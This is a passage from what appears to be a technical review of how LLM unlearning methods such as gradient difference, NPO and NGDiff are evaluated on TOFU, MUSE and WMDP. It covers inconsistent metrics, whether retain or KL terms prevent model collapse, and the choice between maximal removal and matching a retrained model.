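On a more sceptical view, readers usually can't compare rankings from different papers, though both explanations so far assume they can. A published score depends on the starting model, the forget set, the exact objective, the training settings, the test questions and the formula that turns the model's outputs into a number. If two papers differ in several of these, gradient difference can beat NPO in one and lose to it in the other without any real disagreement between them. Until researchers share data, code and scores, readers can infer little about one paper's ranking from another's.

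If this is right, it should be possible to reverse a ranking just by scoring the same trained models differently. Shao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *BalDRO*, report enough separate scores to try it. Their own method concentrates training on the forget examples that are slowest to unlearn, and they ran the usual baselines for comparison. For TOFU's 1% forget set and Llama-2-7B, they give both model utility and fluency, a score that falls as a model's answers turn into gibberish. Dorna and colleagues combine these two by dividing each by the original model's value and taking the harmonic mean. Applied to Shao and colleagues' numbers, the formula gives:

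| | Model utility | Fluency | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.628 | 0.889 | 1.00 |
| Gradient difference | 0.606 | 0.398 | 0.61 |
| NPO | 0.578 | 0.816 | 0.92 |

Gradient difference scores slightly higher on model utility but much lower on the combined score. Model utility excludes answers about the authors the model was meant to forget, whereas Dorna and colleagues measure fluency on those answers. Both scores are defensible, but which method looks less harmful depends on which one is used.

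### Missing comparisons

Many pairs of methods were never tested on the same task. Dorna and colleagues point out that RMU was introduced for WMDP only. UNDIAL, which trains a model towards its own predictions with the unwanted token's logit lowered, first appeared without results on TOFU, MUSE or WMDP. A reader comparing RMU with UNDIAL therefore had to combine papers that shared no benchmark. The benchmarks also differed in their tests, since MUSE included a membership inference test and TOFU did not.

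GA+KL is the least covered of the three baselines. It is not among the nine methods in the OpenUnlearning paper or the eleven tested in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026), and it is also missing from *BalDRO* and *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*. Its best results come from studies that use other metrics, such as Wang and colleagues' calibrated comparison, so nobody can reliably rank it among the newer methods.

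### One name, several formulas

Dorna and colleagues report that the TOFU and MUSE versions of NPO use different formulations. In their library, "NPO" means the bounded loss on the forget set plus ordinary training on the retain set. Wang and colleagues' NPO used a KL penalty instead of ordinary retain-set training, and Zhang and colleagues also ran the bounded loss alone. A method reported to outperform "NPO" may therefore have been compared with any of these versions.

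Studies also define gradient difference differently. Shao and colleagues use the name for any objective that adds a weighted retain loss to a forget loss, which would include NPO with a retain term. Tiwary and colleagues describe TOFU's gradient difference as ascent balanced by either ordinary training or a KL anchor, but TOFU treats these as two separate baselines. Both groups probably ran the usual version in their experiments, but their descriptions don't confirm it.

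Studies even disagree about whether a higher or lower Truth Ratio on the forget set is better. TOFU's version of the formula suits testing whether a model behaves like a retrained one. In OpenUnlearning, Dorna and colleagues changed the formula to measure how much a model knows, so a value near zero on the forget set counts as nearly complete forgetting. Shao and colleagues treat a higher value on the forget set as better. Plain gradient ascent scored 0.002 in their comparison, by far the worst result, but a reader who applied the OpenUnlearning definition to that number would take it for the best.

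### Different starting models and questions

OpenUnlearning replaced TOFU's starting models because users had run into poor quality and tokenisation problems with the old ones. Dorna and colleagues ran all their published comparisons on the smallest new model, which has 1 billion parameters, needs 20 GB of GPU memory and takes about 15 minutes per experiment. But Tiwary and colleagues find that models of this size learn TOFU's answers rather poorly before any unlearning, so retained scores start low whatever the unlearning method. Shao and colleagues still used Llama-2-7B in 2026.

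Even a change of checkpoint within the same model family can shift a method's score by more than the gap between methods. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* repeated its TOFU runs from publicly released starting models for some of its later analyses, and NPO's overall score on the 3-billion-parameter model fell from 0.686 to 0.648. That drop of 0.038 is many times NPO's lead over gradient difference in the main results, which was only 0.002.

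Dorna and colleagues paraphrase the test questions because TOFU tests models on its training questions, which risks rewarding memorised wording. They cite a finding from *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* that simple paraphrasing can raise an unlearned model's score tenfold. A method that suppresses the answer to only one wording of a question may therefore look excellent on the original test but poor on the paraphrased one.

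### ROUGE on long and short answers

MUSE's answers are short, often a single word, while TOFU's are full sentences that repeat much of the question. Dorna and colleagues warn that ROUGE recall on TOFU may therefore reflect the sentence template more than the fact.

*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* quotes two examples that show the size of the effect. One TOFU question asks for a popular book by the fictional author Hsiao Yun-Hwa, and the reference answer uses twelve words before the title, "Artistic Authority: Leading with Creativity". A model that reproduces the opening and then invents a title matches 12 of 17 words, for a ROUGE score of 0.71. A MUSE question asks which three German nuclear plants went offline, and the answer is "Isar 2, Emsland and Neckarwestheim 2". A model that names three other plants can match only the word "and", for a score of 0.17. Both models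 get the fact entirely wrong, so a ROUGE score of 0.5 would suggest some real knowledge on MUSE but might mean none on TOFU.

Tiwary and colleagues dropped ROUGE for this reason and replaced it with novel-entity recall. This metric counts how many of the reference answer's content words and numbers appear in the model's answer, excluding any already in the question. Taken literally, the formula leaves only "Historical", "Fiction" and "writes" for TOFU's question about Carmen Montenegro. "Writes" remains because the question has "write" and the comparison is word for word.

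| Model's answer | ROUGE recall | Novel-entity recall |
|---|---|---|
| The reference sentence, but ending in "Romance" | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| "Historical Fiction" | 0.20 | 0.67 |

ROUGE ranks the wrong answer far above the right one, while novel-entity recall ranks the right one higher. Novel-entity recall is better at detecting the fact, but using it means the paper's results can't be compared with any earlier results reported in ROUGE.

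### Four versions of gradient difference

The next table lists what four recent papers ran under the name of gradient difference. As before, the retain weight is relative to the ascent weight. On TOFU, higher scores are better in both columns. For MUSE-Books, forgetting scores marked "verbatim" measure how much text the model still reproduces, so lower is better.

| Study | Task | Starting model | Retain weight | Training | Forgetting | Retention |
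|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dorna and colleagues | TOFU, 10% | Llama-3.2-1B | 1 to 10 (search) | Batch of 32; epochs not stated | 0.97 (four memorisation scores) | 0.79 (utility and fluency, original = 1) |
| *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* | TOFU, 10% | Llama-3.1-8B | 2.5 | Batch of 128, 10 epochs | 0.87 (progress towards retrained model) | 0.54 (model utility) |
| Tiwary and colleagues | TOFU, 10% | Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | Batch of 16, 7 epochs | 0.97 (1 − novel-entity recall) | 0.02 (novel-entity recall) |
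| Shao and colleagues | TOFU, 1% | Llama-2-7B | 0.25 to 2 (search) | Batch of 8 to 32 (search) | 0.58 (forget quality) | 0.61 (model utility) |
| *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* | MUSE-Books | Llama-2-7B | 100 | Batch of 256, 10 epochs | 0.36 (verbatim ROUGE) | 0.60 (ROUGE) |
| Shao and colleagues | MUSE-Books | Llama-2-7B | 0.25 to 2 (search) | Batch of 8 to 32 (search) | 0.004 (verbatim ROUGE) | 0.07 (ROUGE) |
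| Tiwary and colleagues | MUSE-Books | Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned further | 1 | Batch of 32, 7 or 10 epochs | 0.59 (1 − novel-entity recall) | 0.64 (novel-entity recall) |

Most pairs of rows can't be compared numerically. On TOFU, for example, *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* and Tiwary and colleagues used the same model and forget set, but their results of 0.54 and 0.02 are values of different scores. The number of updates also differed more than fivefold. With 400 forget questions, a batch of 128 gives about 31 updates in ten epochs, while a batch of 16 gives 175 in seven. The run with the smaller batch used less than half the retain weight.

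The most closely matched experiments are on MUSE-Books, where *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* and Shao and colleagues used the same model family, texts and metrics. One version of gradient difference left the model with most of its knowledge of the retain set, but the model still reproduced a fair amount of the novels. With the other version, the model reproduced almost nothing from the novels and lost nearly all its knowledge of the retain set. Shao and colleagues' retrained model scored 0.14 on verbatim text and 0.69 on retained knowledge, so the first version removed too little and the second far too much.

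This also changes whether gradient difference or NPO appears more cautious. In Shao and colleagues' results, NPO retained far more than gradient difference (0.64 against 0.07) and forgot far less, with a verbatim score of 0.60. In *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, NPO retained slightly less than gradient difference (0.52 against 0.60) and forgot slightly more (0.31 against 0.36).

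The retain weight, which was at least fifty times larger in one paper than in the other, is unlikely to explain all of the disagreement. On MUSE-News, *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* used a weight of 1, well inside Shao and colleagues' range, and the results were still far apart. Its model had a retained score of 0.47 and under-unlearned, with a PrivLeak of −88%, while Shao and colleagues' model had a retained score of 0.25 and over-unlearned, with a PrivLeak of +109%. Shao and colleagues also searched higher learning rates and used batches at most an eighth of the size, which gave at least eight times as many updates per epoch. Tiwary and colleagues, with a weight of 1 on MUSE-Books, report a retained score of 0.64, but they used a different starting model and a different metric. These papers do not show how much the weight contributed on its own.

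The safest comparisons are between methods within a single study, and these show a limit of the measurement explanation. Tiwary and colleagues used one codebase and one set of scores throughout. These are their retained scores on TOFU with Llama-3.1-8B:

| Forget set | Gradient difference | NPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| 5% | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| 10% | 0.02 | 0.60 |

The ranking of the two methods reverses as the forget set grows, with the model family and the measurement unchanged, so different scores can't explain the reversal. Training settings might, since NPO ran with five times the learning rate and for ten epochs instead of seven, and a larger forget set means more updates for both methods. Measurement can't explain the worst collapses either. In Shao and colleagues' MUSE runs, plain gradient ascent scored zero for retained knowledge on both News and Books, and no sensible score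 would count that as a success.

### What OpenUnlearning standardises

Dorna and colleagues built OpenUnlearning to remove the avoidable part of this confusion. Before it, each benchmark had its own code for loading data, training and scoring, so researchers had to rewrite a new method for every benchmark, and most tested on only one. The library makes the model, data, unlearning method, metrics and stress tests interchangeable. A researcher can add a method by writing one Python class and a short configuration file, and can then run it on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP. At publication the library had nine methods, sixteen metrics and three stress tests, in which the user tries to recover the knowledge by further training, compressing the model's weights or probing its internal layers.

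OpenUnlearning also lets researchers use a metric from one benchmark on another. PrivLeak, for example, needs a holdout set, which TOFU lacked, so Dorna and colleagues created one by rerunning the original GPT-4 prompts to generate new fictional authors. They added extraction strength, fluency and more membership inference tests to both TOFU and MUSE. They also released more than 450 trained models, so other researchers can compute new metrics on them without repeating the unlearning.

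Even with a configuration file, the user still chooses the retain weight, the learning rate and the number of epochs, which account for many of the differences in the gradient difference table. A change of hardware can also alter a run unintentionally. The library builds on Hugging Face's standard training class, which sets the batch size per GPU. If a user moves a run with a batch of 32 from one GPU to four without editing the file, the effective batch becomes 128. On TOFU's 10% forget set, that cuts the number of updates per epoch from about 13 to about 4. Gradient ascent is so sensitive to the number of steps that this could determine whether the model collapses or forgets very little.

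Dorna and colleagues acknowledge criticism that the existing benchmarks are weak measures of progress, and say that the division into a forget set and a retain set itself needs more scrutiny. Their library makes results on these benchmarks easier to reproduce, but this is useful only to the extent that the benchmarks measure the right thing.

### Adoption in 2026

The library spread quickly after its release in March 2025. By the time of the paper, it had over 250 GitHub stars and more than 20,000 model downloads. TOFU and MUSE are officially maintained there, and both projects direct users to it. Outside contributors have added their own methods, including GRU.

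Later papers seem to have adopted OpenUnlearning less fully. Tiwary and colleagues built all their training and evaluation on it, but replaced ROUGE with novel-entity recall and designed a new privacy test. On MUSE, they also fine-tuned the released starting models on question-answer pairs before unlearning, because the originals had trained only on raw text, a step they credit to Dorna and colleagues. Shao and colleagues report many of the library's metrics, but on an older model. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* uses Llama 3 models on TOFU and adds two composite scores of its own.

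Studies that use the same library can still report very different privacy scores. Dorna and colleagues (the OpenUnlearning paper) and Tiwary and colleagues (*Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*) both ran NPO on TOFU's 10% forget set with Llama-3.2-1B and scored privacy from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. NPO scored 0.06 in the first study and 1.00 in the second. Dorna and colleagues' tests check whether the probabilities the model assigns to the text resemble those of a retrained model. Tiwary and colleagues' attacker sees only the written answers and looks for refusals, repetition and similar oddities. Both results may be correct, because a model can write normal-looking answers while its probabilities remain very unusual. The groups also used different settings for NPO, so the tests may not account for the whole gap.

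The composite scores in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* add another complication. For each forget metric $m$, progress is

$$\frac{|m_{\text{unlearned}} - m_{\text{original}}|}{|m_{\text{retrained}} - m_{\text{original}}|}$$

with a cap at 1. On MUSE-Books, Shao and colleagues' original model had a verbatim score of 0.997 and their retrained model 0.145. With these reference values, a gradient difference model at 0.36 has made 75% of the required progress. One at 0.004 would be at 117%, which the cap reduces to full marks. The formula gives no penalty for overshooting, whereas forget quality and PrivLeak do.

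### A shared codebase and a shared goal

Common code seems to settle how to run gradient difference but not what unlearning is for. OpenUnlearning computes both extraction strength, for which lower is better, and membership scores, for which the best value is the retrained model's. The same trained models can support opposite conclusions, as when gradient difference falls from best to worst in Dorna and colleagues' own ranking. They say that finding the ideal ranking method is beyond the scope of their paper.

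*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a recent survey covering work up to mid-2026, says the field still lacks standardised evaluation. It finds that TOFU, MUSE, WMDP and similar benchmarks are good at detecting whether a model has stopped giving an answer, but can't certify that the knowledge is beyond the reach of someone actively trying to recover it.

The survey also explains why one standard may not suit every use. For copyrighted text, it requires only that the model no longer reproduce the passage when prompted. For memorised personal data, it also requires a weaker trace inside the model, since an attacker may use membership inference. For hazardous knowledge, it requires behaviour equivalent to that of a model that never saw the material. Gradient difference could therefore be adequate for a publisher's complaint and inadequate for WMDP without the two verdicts contradicting each other.

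Xu and colleagues, who reviewed research up to 25 August 2026, reach the compatible conclusion that studies differ in what they try to remove, which part of the system they change and how they test the result. Blocking an answer, deleting a stored record and stopping that record from influencing later behaviour are separate outcomes, and each needs its own evidence. They also find that the choice of retained data and recovery tests affects the reported results.

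One proposed remedy is to set the requirements before judging any method. A claim of removal is accepted only if the target's remaining influence is below one limit, retained ability is above another, and unwanted change elsewhere is below a third. These conditions must hold for every route by which the information could return, under every attack tested, and at every later check. Results are reported separately on six dimensions, including robustness and persistence, instead of as a single total.

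Suppose a user applies a simplified version of this rule to MUSE-Books, requiring a verbatim score of at most 0.2 and a retained score of at least 0.5. The gradient difference model in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* fails on verbatim text, at 0.36, and Shao and colleagues' model fails on retention, at 0.07. If the user relaxes the verbatim limit to 0.4, the first model passes and the second still fails. The verdict then depends on explicit limits rather than on a harmonic mean of the scores.

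Sharing code doesn't settle what those limits should be, but it makes disagreements about them much easier to locate. If two groups score the same released model and reach opposite conclusions, the difference must come from the scores or the limits. If each group trains its own model, the difference could also come from any of the settings in the gradient difference table.

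## Does a retain or KL term prevent the collapse?

If the ascent loss itself causes the collapse, adding a retain or KL term should slow the damage but not stop it, because the ascent term keeps pushing up the loss on the forget set. If poor tuning causes the collapse, a retain or KL term with enough weight should prevent it. Several studies vary this term and score all their own runs the same way, so differences in measurement matter less when comparing runs within a study than when comparing papers.

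### Results at equal weights

Maini and colleagues found that models could start producing gibberish after two epochs of unlearning, even with a retain loss or a KL penalty. Two epochs is about 12 updates on TOFU's 5% forget set and 25 on the 10% set, and the learning rate is still warming up for the first half. In one GA+KL run, they asked Llama-2-7B what was next for the invented author Raven Marais. Its answer began "With a successful Marais Marauders series behind" and then repeated the word "running". No method did much harm on the 1% forget set, so results there can't show whether the extra term prevents collapse.

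Gradient difference, which adds a retain loss to gradient ascent, gave better results than gradient ascent alone, but its runs followed an unusual zig-zag path. Model utility first fell steeply while forget quality rose, then utility slowly recovered while forget quality declined. Maini and colleagues attribute this to an unstable balance between the two losses. The timing is also consistent with the logit gradients, because the retain loss's gradient is small until the model's predictions on retain data have deteriorated.

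Damage was worst on the data closest to the forget set. When Maini and colleagues ran gradient difference on the 5% set with Llama-2-7B, ROUGE dropped sharply on both the forget set and the retain set. It fell less on real authors and barely changed on world facts. The retain loss trains on questions about the other invented authors, so the model lost most on the kind of data this term was supposed to protect. This may be partly because the run sampled at most about a quarter of the retain questions, but the similarity between the forget and retain questions probably matters more, since it makes their gradients overlap.

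Zhang and colleagues also kept the retain weight at 1. On the 1% forget set, their smallest, gradient difference reached its highest forget quality at the sixth update, the same update as plain ascent, and then declined steeply. The retain loss therefore didn't delay the decline on that set. On the larger sets, forget quality peaked below the 0.05 threshold and then fell to a tiny fraction of that value. But forget quality measures behaviour on the forget set, where the retain loss has no direct effect, so these declines are better evidence that the model kept moving away from the retrained model than that its other abilities collapsed. The outputs of their gradient ascent variants, which were often repeated words or gibberish, are stronger evidence of collapse.

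### When does the retain loss fall?

Whether an update harms the retain set depends on the gradients of the two losses. Let $g_F$ be the gradient of the forget loss and $g_R$ that of the retain loss. Gradient difference moves the parameters by $-\eta(\lambda g_R - g_F)$, so to first order the retain loss changes by

$$\Delta L(R) \approx -\eta\left(\lambda \|g_R\|^2 - g_R \cdot g_F\right)$$

where $\|g_R\|$ is the length of the retain gradient. The retain loss falls only if

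$$\lambda > \frac{g_R \cdot g_F}{\|g_R\|^2} = \frac{\|g_F\|}{\|g_R\|}\cos\varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients.

Early in training, while the model still predicts the retain answers well, $\|g_R\|$ is small and the required weight can be far above 1. As the damage grows, $\|g_R\|$ rises and the required weight falls, until the fixed $\lambda$ is enough. On this account, a model trained with a fixed weight takes some damage before the retain loss starts to recover, and it takes less with a larger weight. This would produce a path like the one Maini and colleagues saw.

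Zhang and colleagues varied the retain weight for NPO. On the 10% forget set, raising it from 0 to 5 steadily increased model utility, while forget quality improved up to a weight of 2 and then got worse. They suggest that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while the NPO term removes the facts, which is roughly how a retrained model behaves. When they asked the model to forget half of TOFU, the default weight of 1 gave a forget quality of about $10^{-3}$, but a weight of 5 raised it above 0.05 with utility above 0.55. Forgetting 90% took a weight of 12. A weight of 1 was therefore a poor default even for NPO, whose gradient shrinks as the model forgets. We can't tell from these runs how the same weights would affect gradient difference.

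### Normalised gradient difference

Jin, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning as multi-task optimization*, proposed a way to set the weight afresh at every step. Their method, normalised gradient difference (NGDiff), divides each gradient by its own length before combining them:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left(\frac{g_R}{\|g_R\|} - \frac{g_F}{\|g_F\|}\right)$$

This is gradient difference with $\lambda = \|g_F\| / \|g_R\|$, apart from the overall step size. A cosine is never above 1, so this weight always meets the first-order condition for the retain loss not to rise.

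Suppose a model has two parameters, with retain gradient $g_R = (1, 0)$ and forget gradient $g_F = (3, 4)$. The forget gradient is five times as long as the retain gradient, and the retain gradient needs a weight of at least 3 to keep the retain loss from rising. With equal weights the combined gradient is (−2, −4), and a step with a learning rate of 0.01 raises the forget loss by 0.22 and the retain loss by 0.02. NGDiff divides each gradient by its length, which gives the retain gradient a relative weight of 5. The combined gradient is then (0.4, −0.8), and a step with the same learning rate raises the forget loss by only 0.02 but lowers the retain loss by 0.004.

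The guarantee covers only one small step of plain gradient descent on the current batch. Jin and colleagues ran their experiments with Adam, which rescales the gradient and so changes the direction of the step. A lower loss on the retain batch also doesn't guarantee anything about other text.

They also set the learning rate automatically. Every ten updates, the program computes the retain loss at the current parameters, one step forwards along the combined gradient, and one step backwards. It fits a parabola to the three values and picks the step size at the lowest point. They estimate that this adds about 7% to the computation of gradient difference.

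The table shows their results on TOFU's 10% forget set. Each cell gives ROUGE on the forget set (lower is better), then ROUGE on retain questions (higher is better). All the original models scored about 1.00 on both.

| Model | Weight 1/9 | Weight 1 | Weight 9 | NGDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.027 / 0.308 | 0.805 / 0.992 | 0.024 / 0.747 |
| Falcon-1B | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.001 / 0.305 | 0.041 / 0.434 | 0.021 / 0.428 |
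| GPT2-XL | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.001 / 0.250 | 0.029 / 0.381 | 0.046 / 0.792 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.011 / 0.324 | 0.810 / 0.851 | 0.002 / 0.724 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.410 / 0.517 | 0.945 / 0.944 | 1.000 / 0.999 | 0.009 / 0.996 |

For every model, a larger fixed weight preserved more. At a weight of 1, Llama-2-7B scored 0.324 on retain questions, a little below its 0.36 in the TOFU paper before training on the invented authors. It had apparently lost nearly everything it had learned about the authors in the retain set. A weight of 9 preserved that knowledge but also left most of the forget set intact.

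NGDiff avoided both failures on Llama-2-7B. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* misleadingly describes this result as a 40% gain in model utility. The score rose by 40 percentage points, from 0.324 to 0.724, so it more than doubled, and it measures ROUGE on retain questions alone, not TOFU's model utility. On Jin and colleagues' other measure of retained knowledge for this model, a Truth Ratio where higher is better, NGDiff scored slightly lower (0.334) than gradient difference with equal weights (0.364).

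The table doesn't prove that the weight has to adapt. It has no fixed weight between 1 and 9, and Wang and colleagues' tuned weight for Llama-2-7B was 2. NGDiff also used the automatic learning rate, whose effect Jin and colleagues tested separately on Phi-1.5. With a manually tuned learning rate, NGDiff scored 0.61 on retain questions, against 0.31 for equal weights. The automatic rate raised NGDiff's score to 0.75 but lowered the equal-weight score to 0.03. So the adaptive weight accounts for most of the improvement on this model, and the automatic learning rate can't replace it.

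On MUSE-News, Llama-2-7B's retained score fell from 0.646 to 0.556 with NGDiff, compared with 0.275 for equal weights. But two smaller models collapsed with NGDiff. Phi-1.5's retained score fell from 0.372 to 0.001 and Falcon-1B's from 0.386 to 0.025, although Jin and colleagues write that NGDiff "still performs well" on them. A fixed weight of 9 kept the scores at 0.277 and 0.214 respectively, and on Phi-1.5 it also removed slightly more of the forget set. A large fixed weight can therefore prevent a collapse that an adaptive weight doesn't. Differences in training may have contributed, since Jin and colleagues updated all the parameters of the smaller models but only small added matrices (LoRA adapters) in the 7B ones. Full updates didn't cause a collapse in the TOFU runs, though.

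### Retain loss or KL penalty?

The retain loss requires texts with correct answers, preferably from the original training data, whereas the KL penalty requires only texts. A developer who no longer has the training data, or never had the right to keep it, can compute the penalty on public prompts. Maini and colleagues expect that finding a suitable retain set will be a separate problem outside their benchmark, and suggest looking for data close in meaning to the forget set.

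The KL penalty takes more memory than gradient difference. A frozen copy of a 7-billion-parameter model occupies about 14 GB at two bytes per parameter. Storing the copy's predictions instead may not save much, since the full distributions for 2,000 retain texts of 60 tokens each, with a vocabulary of 32,000, take up nearly 8 GB. The KL penalty adds only modest computation. If a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, as Jin and colleagues assume, gradient difference takes the equivalent of six forward passes for each pair of texts, and GA+KL takes seven because it also runs the frozen copy.

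The retain loss protects only the probability of the correct tokens, while the KL penalty also protects the relative probabilities of incorrect tokens, though only in the contexts where it is computed.

The best side-by-side comparison is in LUME. Ramakrishna and colleagues ran all three baselines on the open model OLMo-7B for ten epochs and measured how well it could still complete retained documents and answer questions about them. Both scores fell to zero under every baseline on all three of the benchmark's tasks, which cover invented stories, invented biographies and real biographies. Under gradient difference, the scores later began to rise again, as utility had on TOFU.

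LUME also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects that the retain set doesn't cover. Plain ascent lowered scores the most, followed by GA+KL and then gradient difference. The retain loss therefore protected the models better than the KL penalty did, even outside the retain set. The setup may have favoured the retain loss, because LUME's formulas have no weights and, in Wang and colleagues' tuning, the KL penalty needed a larger weight than the retain loss.

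Yin and colleagues found the opposite in an ablation of their own method, which adds a persistent push to models that have already been through unlearning. They averaged the results over five such models and tried three kinds of protection:

| Added protection | TOFU model utility |
|---|---|
| None | 0.091 |
| Margin penalty on the retain set | 0.080 |
| KL penalty on unrelated instructions | 0.149 |

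Protecting the retain set worked no better than using no protection. Yin and colleagues explain that forget and retain texts share tokens, so a term that preserves the model's predictions for those tokens on the retain set cancels part of the unlearning update on the forget set. Unrelated instructions share fewer tokens with the forget texts. The comparison is an imperfect guide to the standard baselines because the retain-side term was a margin penalty instead of ordinary training, and the KL penalty kept the model's predictions close to the retrained model's, not the original model's. All three runs also kept the loss terms of the earlier unlearning method, including any retain loss.

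The two studies disagree about which formula protects more, but the choice of data may matter at least as much. A KL penalty on the retain set covers questions about other invented authors, while one on general instructions covers many kinds of ordinary requests. Yin and colleagues report that MMLU accuracy stayed within 0.03 of its earlier level for 11 of 14 methods on the 3B and 8B models, although TOFU utility fell for most methods. Their KL penalty seems to have protected broad knowledge better than the narrow knowledge TOFU tests. None of these experiments varied the data while keeping the formula fixed, so the separate effects of data and formula remain uncertain.

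### Balance point or slower decline

Yin and colleagues also argue that gradient difference settles down. They regard it as the same persistent push as plain ascent, except that the retain loss "pins" it at a stationary point, where the two forces cancel:

$$g_F = \lambda g_R$$

The forget and retain texts share much of their language. On TOFU's 10% task, about 44% of the distinct two-word sequences in the forget set also occur in the retain set. Making the forget answers less likely should therefore eventually raise the retain loss, and the gradient from the retain term would grow until it balanced the gradient from the forget term. Yin and colleagues infer that training for longer would then not change the model further.

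The argument is much stronger for NPO than for gradient difference, because NPO's push fades and even a weak retain pull can stop it. Yin and colleagues concede that under gradient difference the push and pull could balance at any forget probability, however small, unless the retain pull grows fast enough. They don't prove that it does, and instead assume a lower limit on that probability.

Their measurements support the assumption in two of three models, so a balance point, if there is one, evidently doesn't always protect the model. They compared the models' margins, meaning how far the correct token scores above the highest-scoring alternative. After gradient difference on the 10% forget set, the average margin was 1.7 above the retrained model's for the 1B model and 2.6 above for the 3B model. The 8B model ended 0.5 below, with a utility of 0.001, while other methods scored between 0.07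 and 0.15 on the same evaluation. Its ROUGE on real authors and world facts was at most 0.09, so it had also lost abilities that had little to do with the forget set.

Other runs on the same size of model suggest that the retain weight and the length of training matter. On the same forget set, Tiwary and colleagues' run with equal weights collapsed. The run in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* used a larger retain weight and less than a fifth as many updates, and it did not collapse. Because the runs differed in both settings, the effect of each is unclear.

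Even in the two smaller models, the margins only show where the models were when training stopped. Showing that they had reached a balance would require training them further and finding that they no longer changed. The available evidence is against such a balance. In Ramakrishna and colleagues' runs with gradient difference, scores on the retain set were rising while the membership inference AUC on forgotten biographies kept falling, from 1 at the start to below 0.5 after the seventh epoch. Zhang and colleagues found that the KL divergence from the original model on the forget set grew explosively under gradient difference, as it did under plain ascent. In both studies, the model was still moving away from its original behaviour on the forget set, whatever was happening on the retain set.

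The formula for gradient difference allows the collapse. The retain loss cannot fall below zero, but the forget loss can rise without limit. If a model can learn to treat the two sets differently, it can keep lowering the combined objective at any fixed $\lambda$ by doing worse on the forget set while its retain loss stays low. The same is true of GA+KL, because a KL divergence can't fall below zero either. Only a strong enough link between the two losses would create a minimum. Jin and colleagues prove that several weighting schemes reach an optimal trade-off, in which neither loss can improve without worsening the other, but only if training converges, and they acknowledge that the minimum is not always achievable.

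A second term can therefore prevent a collapse on the data it covers without stopping the ascent. At a weight of 1 it often fails to do so, as in the TOFU runs and four of Jin and colleagues' five models. A larger or adaptive weight kept most of the retained knowledge in several 15-epoch runs, which counts against the view that the ascent loss makes collapse inevitable at any practical length of training. These runs don't establish that the protection is permanent. In Zhang and colleagues' 2,000-step simulation, which used equal weights, the damage was still growing at the end. A comparable language-model run with a well-chosen weight, scored on abilities outside the retain set as well, would be a much better test of whether the second term prevents the collapse or only postpones it.

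## Should unlearning remove as much as possible or match a retrained model?

A retain or KL term limits damage outside the forget set, but it doesn't determine how much the model's performance on the forget set should change. Some researchers aim for maximum removal, leaving as little of the unwanted content as possible. Others aim for matching, making the model indistinguishable from the retrained model. The original model scores higher on the forget set than the retrained one, so both goals require lowering that score. They conflict only once the score falls below the retrained model's. Gradient difference often pushes it well below, so the method's ranking depends heavily on the goal.

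### Who needs which goal

Maximum removal suits hazardous knowledge, because nobody has reason to object if a model ends up worse at making pathogens than one that never read about them. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) have the developer supply examples of wanted and unwanted abilities, which need not come from the training data. The model should keep the wanted abilities and stay bad at the unwanted ones, even after an attacker fine-tunes it to restore them. They run several such attacks and judge the model by the most successful one.

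Even here, what matters is how much an attacker can recover, so the lowest score isn't always the best. On WMDP's four-option questions, a model with none of the relevant knowledge scores about 25% by chance. A model that scores 5% must still contain some information about which answers are right, because it picks them much less often than chance, and an attacker could exploit that information.

Privacy calls for matching, which is what Lee and colleagues (a different group) measure with MUSE's PrivLeak score.

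### How over-unlearning gives the data away

Suppose a model has a loss of about 2.0 on hospital records it has never seen and 0.5 on records it trained on. Gradient ascent then raises the loss on one patient's record from 0.5 to 9. An insurer that has a copy of this record and some similar ones computes the model's loss on each. The patient's record still stands out, because its loss is now far above 2.0 instead of below it. It would look like a record the model had never seen only if its loss were around 2.0.

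The insurer may learn more from the high loss than from the low one, because the high loss suggests that someone asked for this record to be removed. According to *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* (Deepak, Mou and colleagues, 2025), an attacker may be able to infer what a developer deliberately unlearned even when none of it is retrievable, and this can expose both the sensitive data and the developer's internal policies. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (Chen, Pal and colleagues, 2026) found that unlearning leaves detectable "fingerprints" in a model's behaviour and internal representations.

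Matching a retrained model does not always protect privacy either. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* describes an attack that extracts removed data even after exact retraining, if the attacker can query both the original and retrained models.

### One set of models, two rankings

The clearest example of the conflict is the eight-method TOFU comparison by Dorna and colleagues. They gave each method three scores from 0 to 1, where higher is better:

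- Memorisation is the harmonic mean of four measures of forgetting: one minus extraction strength, one minus the share of answer tokens that the model ranks first, one minus the probability of a paraphrased answer, and one minus their version of the Truth Ratio.
- Privacy is the harmonic mean of four membership inference scores, each of which measures how closely the model's result matches the retrained model's.
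- Utility combines model utility and fluency, as described earlier.

The last two columns of the table give the harmonic mean of these scores, with and without privacy. These means are calculated from the rounded scores, so some differ from the published totals by 0.01.

| Model or method | Memorisation | Privacy | Utility | With privacy | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
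| Retrained model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.76 |
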